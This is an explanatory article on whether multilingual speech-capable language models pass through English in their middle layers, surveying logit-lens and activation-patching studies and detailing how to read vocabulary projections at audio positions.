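# Do Multilingual Speech Models Work Through English? Reading Their Intermediate Layers with the Logit Lens

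## How speech enters a language model and how its layers can be read

An audio-conditioned language model takes speech or other sound as input, with or without text. A user can ask it a question aloud, or give it a recording to summarise or translate, and it usually answers in writing. Most of these models are built from existing text models, many of which were trained mainly on English. This raises the question of whether they convert speech in other languages into English, or something close to it, while producing an answer.

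The intermediate language is easy to check in a cascade, an older kind of speech system, because anyone can read the transcript it produces. A speech recogniser writes the transcript, a text model works on it, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud if the user wants sound. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) still rates the cascade a strong baseline, but notes that a transcript drops the speaker's tone and emotion, errors in one stage compound in the next, and running several systems in series takes time. An audio-conditioned language model skips the transcript, so the only intermediate results a person can inspect are very long lists of numbers.

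### From a sound wave to an answer

Suppose a user plays a model a two-second recording of the French sentence *il est mort à Osaka mardi* (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), then types *où est-il mort ?* (where did he die?). The recorded sentence is an example from *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

The recording starts as a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements usually taken 16,000 times per second. At that rate, the sentence comes to 32,000 numbers. The series doesn't mark where one word stops and the next begins, and it mixes what was said with the speaker's voice and the noise of the room.

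A speech encoder turns the waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many models use the encoder from Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Whisper first computes a spectrogram, which records the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands, with one column every 10 milliseconds. The French sentence gives 200 columns. Two small convolution layers reduce these to one vector per 20 milliseconds, or 100 in all. A stack of transformer layers, the type of network also used in current language models, then revises each vector using information from the others.

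These 100 vectors do not yet suit the language model, because developers usually train it separately from the encoder. The modality adapter, a small network between the two, maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, where the model also represents written words. The adapter often also shortens the sequence. According to Arora and colleagues, a shorter sequence takes less computation in training and use, and it helps if speech and text arrive at roughly the same rate.

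Two kinds of adapter are common. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) converts each vector separately, using matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear step between them. A Q-Former has a fixed number of trainable query vectors. For each query, it averages all the encoder's vectors, giving more weight to those that match the query, so it outputs one vector per query however long the input is. A window-level Q-Former does this for each short stretch of sound in turn, which preserves the order of events.

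Ògúnrèmí and colleagues compared three models whose parts differ in ways that matter for everything one later reads out of them:

| Model | Speech encoder | Modality adapter | Language model | Speech per adapter vector | Vectors for two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Whisper Large v2, frozen | Window-level Q-Former | Vicuna 13B, lightly tuned | 340 ms | about 6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper Large v3, trained further | MLP | Qwen2 7B, frozen | 40 ms | 50 |
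| Phi-4-Multimodal | Custom recognition encoder, trained in the first stage only | MLP | Phi-4-mini, frozen | 80 ms | 25 |

"Frozen" means that the developers left the component's weights unchanged while joining the parts. SALMONN also has a second encoder, for sounds in general, whose output joins Whisper's before the adapter. The length of time each vector covers differs greatly between models. If the word *mort* lasts 320 milliseconds, it spans eight vectors in Qwen2-Audio, each covering less time than most single speech sounds, but does not quite fill one vector in SALMONN.

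The language model now receives a single sequence, with the adapter's vectors in the audio positions and the tokens of the typed question in the text positions after them. A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs again, until *à Osaka* is complete. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-Omni, which has the same design, with an audio encoder supplying the audio positions of a 48-layer text model.

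### Three other designs

The full Whisper model is an encoder-decoder speech recogniser. Its decoder also writes text token by token, and Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model", but its sequence contains no audio positions. It instead receives the encoder's vectors through a separate attention step. Special tokens at the start of the sequence specify the spoken language and whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English. The training data held 680,000 hours of audio, of which 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with English text. Any model that reuses Whisper's encoder therefore starts with a network trained on both transcription and translation into English.

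Another family of models learns from sequences that mix speech units with text tokens. A speech unit is a discrete code made by sorting an encoder's vectors into a limited number of clusters, which tend to resemble speech sounds. As Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) explain in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, developers build the training data from a recording with a time-aligned transcript. They assign each word to speech or text, then merge neighbouring words of the same kind into spans. For example, one sequence has the written words "the monkey climbed", then several speech units with names like Hu14 and Hu62, then the written word "tree". The model learns to predict the next item, whether it is a speech unit or a text token, so it can continue a spoken sentence in speech.

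In 2026 two developers released large open models without a speech encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model cuts the waveform into chunks of 40 milliseconds, or 640 samples, and projects each chunk straight into the language model's input space. The French sentence fills 50 positions. The two smallest Gemma 4 models still use an encoder, which has 305 million parameters. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, starts from a spectrogram instead. It sorts the spectrogram's values into discrete bins, looks up a learned vector for each bin and adds the vectors, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026).

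Removing the encoder seems to move its work into the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 English utterances, changed the text and picture that accompanied each one, and measured how much the internal vectors at the audio positions changed. In Gemma 4 12B, the vectors stayed nearly the same through the first 12 of 48 layers, with a similarity score well above 0.9 out of 1, and then drifted with the context. This early stability is what a separate encoder would show, since it has no access to the text or picture. In the smaller version of Inkling, the vectors hardly responded to context until the last layer, so the test does not show where encoding ends in that model. Comparing models by depth can therefore mislead, because layer 10 of Gemma 4 12B is probably still doing work that SALMONN completes before its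 language model begins.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The language model processes sound and text through the same layers. For a text position, it looks up the token's vector in a table. For an audio position, the vector comes from the adapter, or from the projection in an encoder-free model. Within a model, vectors have the same width at every position and layer, which is 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-Omni. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers, so it produces 2,400 hidden states for the 50 audio positions of the French sentence.

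Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms what the position now holds. In these models, attention runs only backwards, so a position cannot draw on anything that comes after it. Fan and colleagues point out that in Qwen3-Omni the audio precedes the written question, so the hidden states at the audio positions cannot depend on the question. Gemma 4 12B usually takes text first and audio last, so its hidden states at the audio positions can depend on the question.

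A layer also does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

hidden state after layer *n* = hidden state after layer *n* − 1 + the change computed by layer *n*

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. For written input, the stream at the start holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

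To make its prediction, the model normalises the final hidden state, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary (152,064 in Qwen3-Omni), and each row yields one score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

### The logit lens

In a 2020 post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described taking this last step early in GPT-2, a text model from OpenAI. The method applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from layers before the final one and shows which tokens score highest. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the top tokens were often a fair guess at the next word, which later layers refined. Nostalgebraist called the method the logit lens. It is also known as vocabulary projection.

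The logit lens can work because the final hidden state in the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the change from every layer, and the unembedding matrix acts on a sum term by term. Leaving normalisation aside, each layer's contribution therefore directly raises or lowers the score of each token. Applying the matrix after layer 20 shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to three audio-conditioned language models and gives the same rationale, that each layer adds information to the stream and so promotes the concepts it encodes. The method needs no training, unlike a probe, which is a separate classifier that researchers fit to the hidden states.

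*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the main limitation of the logit lens as the assumption that intermediate states lie in the same vector space as the output vocabulary. If a middle layer stores the idea of death along a direction that only later layers translate into the direction for "died", the lens will miss it. Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, which corrects for such shifts between layers. Even with this correction, failure to find a word is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

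It is also not obvious why the lens should yield words at audio positions. At a text position, the model has learned to predict the next token, and the lens shows that prediction forming. At an audio position in the common design, the input contains no written token, and training provides no correct next word because it scores only the text that the model writes in reply.

A hidden state at an audio position has the same width as one at a text position, so the unembedding matrix can convert it into a ranking of the vocabulary. The matrix would also produce a ranking from a random vector of that width. The ranking for audio may be meaningful because the layers use the same weights at every position, and in Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal those weights come from a text model that stayed frozen. Training could succeed only if the adapter produced vectors that the text model could already process.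 The layers are then likely to add information to those vectors in much the same form as they do for text.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general account, in which a model trained on several kinds of data learns one shared space. Inputs with similar meanings lie close together in that space, whether they are French, Chinese, program code, pictures or sound. If the text model learned mostly from one language, that language's words act as reference points in the space, and the lens returns the nearest one. On this account, a spoken word could produce a written one without a transcription step, and the written word could be in a different language from the speaker's. Wu and colleagues included SALMONN in their tests.

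Researchers also choose which positions to read. Yang and colleagues mostly read the hidden states at the end of a written prompt, such as the last word of "The speaker's gender is". There the lens shows the answer the model is forming, which the language of the prompt has already influenced. Fan and colleagues read the audio positions, where the lens shows how the model has interpreted the sound, so it makes sense to start there for the French sentence.

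The vocabularies of these models contain pieces of many languages, so when the speaker says *mort*, the highest-scoring token could be the French word itself, which would amount to a transcription. It could also be English "died", a Chinese character with the same meaning, an English word that only sounds similar, like "more", or a fragment with no visible connection to the sentence. Vicuna, the text model inside SALMONN, was trained mostly on English, with a much smaller share of other languages. When someone speaks French to a model built on such a text model, which words, and in which language, can a researcher read from its middle layers?

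## Deciding what would count as an English pivot

A model uses an English pivot if it passes through English, or through English-like states, when neither its input nor its output is English. If someone speaks French to a model and wants the answer in English, English words in the middle layers could just be an early form of that answer.

The claim also covers two different processes. A model might translate a French word into an English one and continue from there, or it might hold the word's meaning in a form closer to English words than to French ones, without translating it. Since 2024, researchers have debated which process text models use, and most hypotheses about speech come from that debate. The experiments below all used written input.

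### English words inside Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of text models from Meta. They knew of no earlier empirical test of the question. The training data was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. It held two trillion tokens, so even the Chinese share came to 2.6 billion.

They wrote three kinds of prompt, each with one obvious next word:

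- A translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then gave a fifth French word, such as *fleur* (flower), and left the Chinese blank.
- A repetition prompt showed several Chinese words twice each and left out the last copy.
- A cloze prompt described a thing without naming it, for example something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens, and asked for the word.

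The Chinese answers were all single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the researchers could read the probabilities of both words directly from the logit lens. They found 139 such words. They also ran the prompts in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English translation.

They applied the lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the answer. In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word 花 nor the English "flower" had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English rose sharply around the middle, then declined while Chinese grew, overtook it, and peaked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

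In the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, but in the other languages English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenisation explains the difference. Every Chinese word in the test had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian.

Two more measures helped them interpret the detour. Entropy is high when the lens spreads probability over many tokens and low when it favours a few. Token energy is the extent to which a hidden state points in directions that affect token scores. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the translation task went through three phases:

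| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to a random guess | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, the lens assigns a high probability to an English word, yet most of the hidden state has little effect on which word it is. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a concept space, rather than concluding that the model translates into English and then starts again from the English word. A concept space is a region of hidden states that encodes meaning largely independently of language. English words lie closest to the concepts in this space because the model was trained on so much English.

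Low token energy fits this interpretation but does not prove it, because a hidden state that held the English word "flower" plus a lot of information about the context would also have low token energy. The experiment establishes that English words become readable before Chinese ones, but not that the later layers use the English words.

### Models with other training languages

Word lists are an artificial test, so Wu and colleagues tried ordinary text. They ran Llama-3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and, at each layer, compared the score of the Chinese token that actually came next with the score of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither scored better than chance. The English token scored higher from about layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, and the Chinese token led only at the very end.

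If English leads because of the training data, Chinese should lead in a model trained mostly on Chinese. When Baichuan-2, one such model, processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and its final layers closer to English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, no language clearly led in the middle layers, and the closest tokens there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

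BLOOM still seems to represent the two languages similarly. Wu and colleagues compared its hidden states for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. The states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. A model can therefore have a shared space that the logit lens cannot decode into words.

Japanese allows a finer comparison because developers have added it to models in different ways. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and with LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the answer was in Japanese, the middle layers showed English in Llama-2, both languages in Swallow, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp. LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured Japanese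 when the answer was in Chinese, but English when it was in French. A single model may therefore have more than one latent language, meaning the language that a measuring method assigns to an intermediate state.

Zhong and colleagues also asked a small set of questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers produced answers that suited the culture of the latent language, and later layers corrected them. This suggests that the latent language can affect the content of an answer as well as the word for it, though a model might also start with the most common answer in its training data for reasons unrelated to the latent language.

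Cohere's Aya-23 covers 23 languages and often comes up in this debate as a less English-centred model. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to the 8-billion-parameter version during English-to-Chinese translation and found several languages, including Japanese, in layers 20 to 27. English still had the highest probability. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the final layers, and in Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated. English was the input language in this example, so the English tokens are not evidence of a pivot. The Japanese tokens are more informative because Japanese was neither the input nor the output language.

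Most of these studies looked for only a few languages. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) checked for the correct word in any of 36 languages. They had models translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu. Of the correct words that the lens showed before the model switched to the target language, 30.7% were English in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama 3.1. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. A search limited to English and the target language would therefore have missed more than half of these words in both models. The instructions were always in English, which may have raised the English shares.

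The Qwen family needs separate consideration because it includes Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found English in the middle layers of Mistral-7B before it answered in Chinese, Japanese or Russian. They found none in Qwen1.5, which was trained on large amounts of both Chinese and English. Newer versions may differ, since Qwen-3 moved towards English tokens at an earlier layer than the two models it was compared with in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese.

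The training mix of a speech model's underlying text model therefore suggests what to expect at first. English is likely to show up in SALMONN, whose text model learned mostly from English, and is less certain to in Qwen2-Audio. The result also depends on the measuring method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found that different methods give different results for the same hidden states, and that the plain logit lens leans most towards English.

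### Content words and function words

If a model translated whole sentences into English, the small grammatical words should appear in English as well as the nouns. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) checked this by letting four models write freely. Given the opening *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* (the boat was sailing smoothly on the), Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a calm lake and the sun. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared, but it did not show English versions of *du* and *le*.

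The researchers had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the lens output. For Mandarin, the rates were 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and articles seldom did in Llama and Aya.

This makes sentence-by-sentence translation unlikely, at least in those two models. But the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because function words rarely have a single equivalent. *Du* can correspond to "of the", "from the", "some" or nothing at all, so a search for matching words will miss some cases. Words spelled the same in both languages cause the opposite problem, since Dutch *water* looks like English whether or not the model used English. Schut and colleagues marked such words separately.

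Schut and colleagues also tested whether English has a special influence on the output. They made steering vectors from sentences in different languages. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's hidden states to push it towards a topic, such as animals. English vectors worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. The researchers argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well in a fully language-neutral space.

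The steering result is stronger evidence than a lens reading because steering changes the model's output. It supports an English bias but does not show that the model translates. English vectors could also work better because the model learned clearer versions of its concepts from English, which makes up much more of its training text.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In one run, Llama-2 7B translated the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the other it translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the book prompt into the same place in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

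When the researchers copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it wrote *libro*, Italian for "book". The output language was therefore in place several layers before the concept, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the concept was still tied to the input language. They averaged the hidden states for the same word from five prompts, with input in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt at the word to be translated. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when the states came from a single prompt, whereas the average should have been useless if each language had its own version of the concept. Averaging several prompts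 with the same pair of languages did not produce a similar gain. The method also worked in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23.

These results are good evidence that different languages share a representation of simple concepts, but they do not rule out an English pivot. If the model had already turned the German, Dutch and Spanish words into the English word "book" by this stage, their average would also be "book", and the test would still have succeeded.

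One way to address this gap is to take English out of the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, including one mixture without English. They then broke the models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the languages.

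In the 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers tended to favour one language, while those in the middle layers responded to several. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with features most multilingual at layers 5 and 6. A shared middle space can therefore form without English. However, these models had only about 178 million parameters, and Harrasse and colleagues accept that an English-dominant model may still align its shared space with English.

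### An English default before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find when a model settles on a language and when it settles on content. They chose sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another, then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied states from unrelated sentences.

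In Gemma-3 4B, when the successful run was a translation into English, copying had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, most outputs switched to English, and states from unrelated sentences worked just as well as states from the right one, so the copied state was supplying the language but not the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying from a successful run of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected by chance.

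Switching to other languages mostly took until layers 22 to 24 and worked less often. It succeeded for 44% of sentences when the choice was between Khmer and Chinese, but for only 8% when it was between Ukrainian and Russian. Two other models showed the same order:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
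| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Patching alone does not show that English is the model's default, because the copied states came from runs in which the model was supposed to write English. It shows only that a switch to English can take effect early. Better evidence comes from a logit lens check on Gemma-3 as it translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. The combined probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end, so the model was moving toward English output before it switched to Norwegian. However, English was the source language, so this check does not meet the condition for a pivot. Qian and Scherrer also found that switches to other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet took effect as early as switches to English.

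That last finding may explain an apparent conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who found that the output language came before the concept. Their output language was Italian, which probably belongs to the early group.

The order affects what the lens shows. If a hidden state already carries a general push towards English, a concept that arrives one layer later may come out as an English word even if the concept is language-neutral. The lens would then show "flower" although the model had not translated anything.

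### Five explanations for one spoken word

Suppose a French speaker records the single word *fleur* and types a request, in Spanish, for the Spanish equivalent. The correct answer is *flor*. Neither the input nor the output is English, so the test meets the condition for a pivot. The middle layers could represent the word in at least five ways:

| Hypothesis | What the model holds | Words the lens should favour | Is it an English pivot? |
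|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | The English word, which later layers turn into Spanish | "flower" | Yes, in the strict sense |
| English-biased concept space | The idea of a flower, stored closest to English words | "flower", with other languages behind | Yes, in a looser sense |
| Language-neutral concepts | The idea of a flower, about equally close to every language | "flower", *flor*, *fleur* and 花 together | No |
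| Transcription in the spoken language | The written French word | *fleur* | No |
| English sound-alikes | The sound of the word, in English pieces | "floor" | No |

Translation into English gives the strongest prediction, because it should remove any distinction that English does not express. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you", so a model that worked only from the English word could not tell whether to use *tú* or *usted* in Spanish. If the model instead used an English-biased concept space, the distinction could remain in a part of the hidden state that the lens does not decode, even if the lens gave "you" for both.

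The patching experiments and the model trained without English support the idea of language-neutral concepts. However, the row of translations in the table is an ideal case. BLOOM's middle layers produced similar states for sentences with the same meaning, but the lens returned mostly symbols.

The text experiments have no real counterpart to transcription, because a typed prompt already contains *fleur*, while a speech model has to work the word out from sound. After that, its text layers could process the word much as if someone had typed it, and an English pivot could still appear in a later layer.

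Sound-alikes are also specific to speech. A text model that has seen little French may represent French sounds with the English word pieces that match them most closely. This is a form of transliteration, because the tokens represent a word's sound regardless of their own meaning. If "floor" appears for the French "fleur" (flower), for example, it matches the sound but not the meaning. A researcher who only counted the languages of the top tokens would record it as English and mistake it for evidence of a pivot.

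A model could combine several of these. It might match sounds in its first layers, arrive at the French spelling a little later and reach the concept after that. It could also treat nouns differently from articles, as the text models did. A claim about a pivot therefore has to specify which layers, positions and kinds of word it covers.

### What the logit lens can tell apart

The five hypotheses form ten pairs. The lens separates six of them if the researcher chooses suitable words, helps with three and fails with one:

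| | English-biased concept space | Language-neutral concepts | Transcription | English sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation into English** | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **English-biased concept space** | | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Language-neutral concepts** | | | Partly | Yes |
| **Transcription** | | | | Yes |

The lens cannot separate translation into English from an English-biased concept space, because "flower" is the top-ranked word in both cases. More recordings or a larger word list would not help, but a patching experiment could. A researcher could find a layer where the lens gives "you" for both *tu* and *vous*, then copy the hidden states for *tu* into the run for *vous*. If the Spanish output changed from *usted* to *tú*, those states must have held more than the English word.

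English-biased and language-neutral concepts differ in degree. "Flower" might score slightly or far higher than *flor*, and there is no agreed threshold for calling the difference a bias. The vocabulary can also distort the comparison. If "flower" is a single token and the Spanish or French word is split into pieces, English has an advantage that has little to do with the concept. Comparing models with different training languages, as Wu and colleagues did with Llama-3 and Baichuan-2, is more informative than a single score. The same problems arise when distinguishing language-neutral concepts from translation into English.

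Language-neutral concepts and transcription both predict *fleur*, but only language-neutral concepts also predict translations beside it. The search should therefore include languages that play no part in the task, such as German (*Blume*) or Chinese. If only *fleur* appears, transcription is the simpler explanation.

Even the pairs marked "yes" depend on the word, and *fleur* is a poor choice. English "flower" comes from Old French and still sounds rather like *fleur*, so the lens might return "flower" because of its sound or its meaning. If the vocabulary splits these words into pieces, the top token could also be "fl", which begins *fleur*, *flor*, "flower" and "floor" and so would fit all five hypotheses. *Chien* works better because its English translation ("dog"), its Spanish translation (*perro*) and an English sound-alike, which would probably begin with "sh", all start differently.

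The layer numbers from text models do not apply directly to speech. This is because most of the lens studies read the position where the model was about to write its answer, while at an audio position the model has only just received the word.

The experiment should also control for the language of the instructions. A typed question that follows the audio, as in Qwen3-Omni, cannot affect the audio positions, but an English instruction placed before the audio can. Running the same recording with that instruction in French or Spanish would show how much of the English comes from the prompt.

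## How to compute the readout at audio positions

A spoken word usually spans several audio positions, and each position has a hidden state after every layer. To see how a model represents *mort* in *il est mort à Osaka mardi*, a researcher finds the positions that cover the word, saves their hidden states and converts each one into a ranking of the vocabulary. This takes little compute, but deciding what counts as finding a word is harder, because a search through hundreds of hidden states turns up some words by chance.

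### From a word to its audio positions

A forced aligner is a program that uses a recording's correct transcript to estimate when each word starts and ends. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues ran the Montreal Forced Aligner on their English and French recordings and used existing alignments for ten other languages. Sternberg and colleagues took their word times from Whisper.

The researcher then divides these times by the length of speech that each adapter vector covers. Suppose the aligner places *mort* between 520 and 840 milliseconds. Counting positions from 0, the word fills these:

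| Model | Speech per position | Positions for *mort* | Positions shared with a neighbouring word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | 13–20 | None |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 80 ms | 6–10 | 6 and 10 |
| SALMONN | 340 ms | 1–2 | Both |

In SALMONN, a token read at either position could come from *est* or *à* instead. In all three models, the researcher must also add the number of tokens that come before the audio, such as those in an instruction or a marker that opens the recording.

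Even exact word times would give only approximate boundaries inside the model. The speech encoder mixes information from across the clip, so position 13 may already reflect later sounds. The language model cannot attend to later positions, so it may not identify a word until the word is nearly over. Extending the span by a position or two would capture these late signals but would also include part of the next word.

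### The formula

The researcher runs the model once on the recording and the prompt, saving the hidden state at every audio position after every layer. The logit lens then gives each vocabulary token a probability:

*p*(*v* | *i*, *ℓ*) = softmax( *W* · norm( *h*(*i*, *ℓ*) ) ) at entry *v*

- *i* is the audio position and *ℓ* is the layer.
- *h*(*i*, *ℓ*) is the hidden state at that position after that layer, a list of *d* numbers.
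- norm is the model's final normalisation.
- *W* is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token and *d* columns.
- *v* is the token of interest.
- softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

Many current models normalise with norm(*h*) = *g* × *h* / *r*, where *r* is the root mean square of the numbers in *h* and *g* is a learned list of weights, one for each number. Dividing by *r* scales every logit by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, while multiplying by *g* can change the order. Yang and colleagues write the formula without normalisation, so implementing it literally could give different rankings.

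At the last layer, the lens should reproduce the model's own next-token probabilities exactly, which gives a simple check for mistakes. If it doesn't, the code has probably skipped the normalisation or applied it twice. Applying it twice is an easy mistake when the software stores the last hidden state already normalised.

A clip with 40 audio positions gives 1,920 hidden states across Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers. Each hidden state yields 152,064 probabilities, or 292 million in total, so it is more practical to save only the top few tokens for each state, plus the rank and probability of target words chosen in advance.

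### Rank or probability

A word's rank is its position when the tokens are sorted by score, with 1 at the top. Fan and colleagues use ranks because ranks are comparable across layers, whereas the scale of the logits changes with depth. For example, the same word might be the top token in two layers but have a probability of 2% in one and 20% in the other.

A token's rank doesn't show how probable it is. Some token always ranks first, even when the lens spreads probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, as it did in the first half of Llama-2's layers. Saving the entropy of each distribution shows where this happens. Unlike ranks, probabilities can also be added up. Sternberg and colleagues summed them over all text tokens and over all speech units to see which kind had the higher total at each layer.

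Yang and colleagues score a short list of possible answers instead. When they tested whether a model had recognised the spoken language, they counted a hidden state as correct if it gave the right label a higher probability than seven others. This gives a known chance level of one in eight. The method is risky for studying a pivot language, though, because one of "dog", *chien* and *perro* will always score highest, even if all three rank below 50,000 in the full vocabulary.

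### Words split into several tokens

The lens scores individual tokens, so it gives no single score for a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem in Chinese by choosing only single-token words. Many words in other languages are split into several tokens, so researchers commonly use the first token to represent the whole word. Sternberg and colleagues also convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation before comparing.

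The first token may be ambiguous because competing answers can share it. Fan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only questions whose possible answers began with different tokens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of text models, handles names of several words by taking the best rank among the first tokens of the longer words and removing any token that two competing names share. That rule would also suit a pivot test, where a piece such as "fl" should not count for both *fleur* and "flower".

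*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to recover the whole expression. In one example, a text model must work out "black hole" from a description. The lens returns "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well. The method gives the model this first token and the original text, lets it propose completions, and compares a representation of each one with the hidden state. Given the correct first token, the models supplied the right remainder in 89.9% of cases. But they also had the written description, and there may be no such text at an audio position. A model trained mostly on English might also complete an ambiguous token as an English word.

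Vocabularies also often have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space. Accepting all of them is reasonable, but each extra form makes an accidental match more likely.

### Pooling over positions and layers

A researcher can read a written prompt at its last position, where the model is about to answer, but a spoken word has no obvious position to read. In Sternberg and colleagues' recordings, the median word covered six positions. In 82.2% of the cases where the written word appeared in the top 10 at a given layer, it appeared at only one or two positions. Fan and colleagues likewise found that only 4–30% of a clip's audio positions carried the relevant concept.

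The readings therefore need pooling, which means combining them into one result per word. Sternberg and colleagues compared five rules on an interleaved model based on Llama, using English speech. They report Recall@10, the share of target words found among the 10 highest-scoring candidates:

| Pooling rule | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| The word appears at any position in its span | 61.7% |
| It appears in the last quarter of the span | 38.6% |
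| It appears at the last position | 33.9% |
| It appears at the first position | 9.2% |
| Average share of positions where it appears | 22.9% |

The first position does badly partly because the model has processed only the start of the word. The average is low because every position without a signal counts as a failure. Averaging the hidden states before applying the lens has a similar drawback, since a signal at two of eight positions would be averaged with six vectors that lack it.

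Taking the best position is the most sensitive rule, but it gives more chances of a match to long words, slow speakers and models with short time steps. *Mort* gets eight chances per layer in Qwen2-Audio and two in SALMONN, so higher recall in Qwen2-Audio would not by itself show a clearer representation. Fan and colleagues faced a related problem when they replaced recordings with silence, because the silent clips filled fewer positions. They therefore also compared each recording with an unrelated one, which filled a similar number of positions (43.6 on average, against 47.9 for the original recordings).

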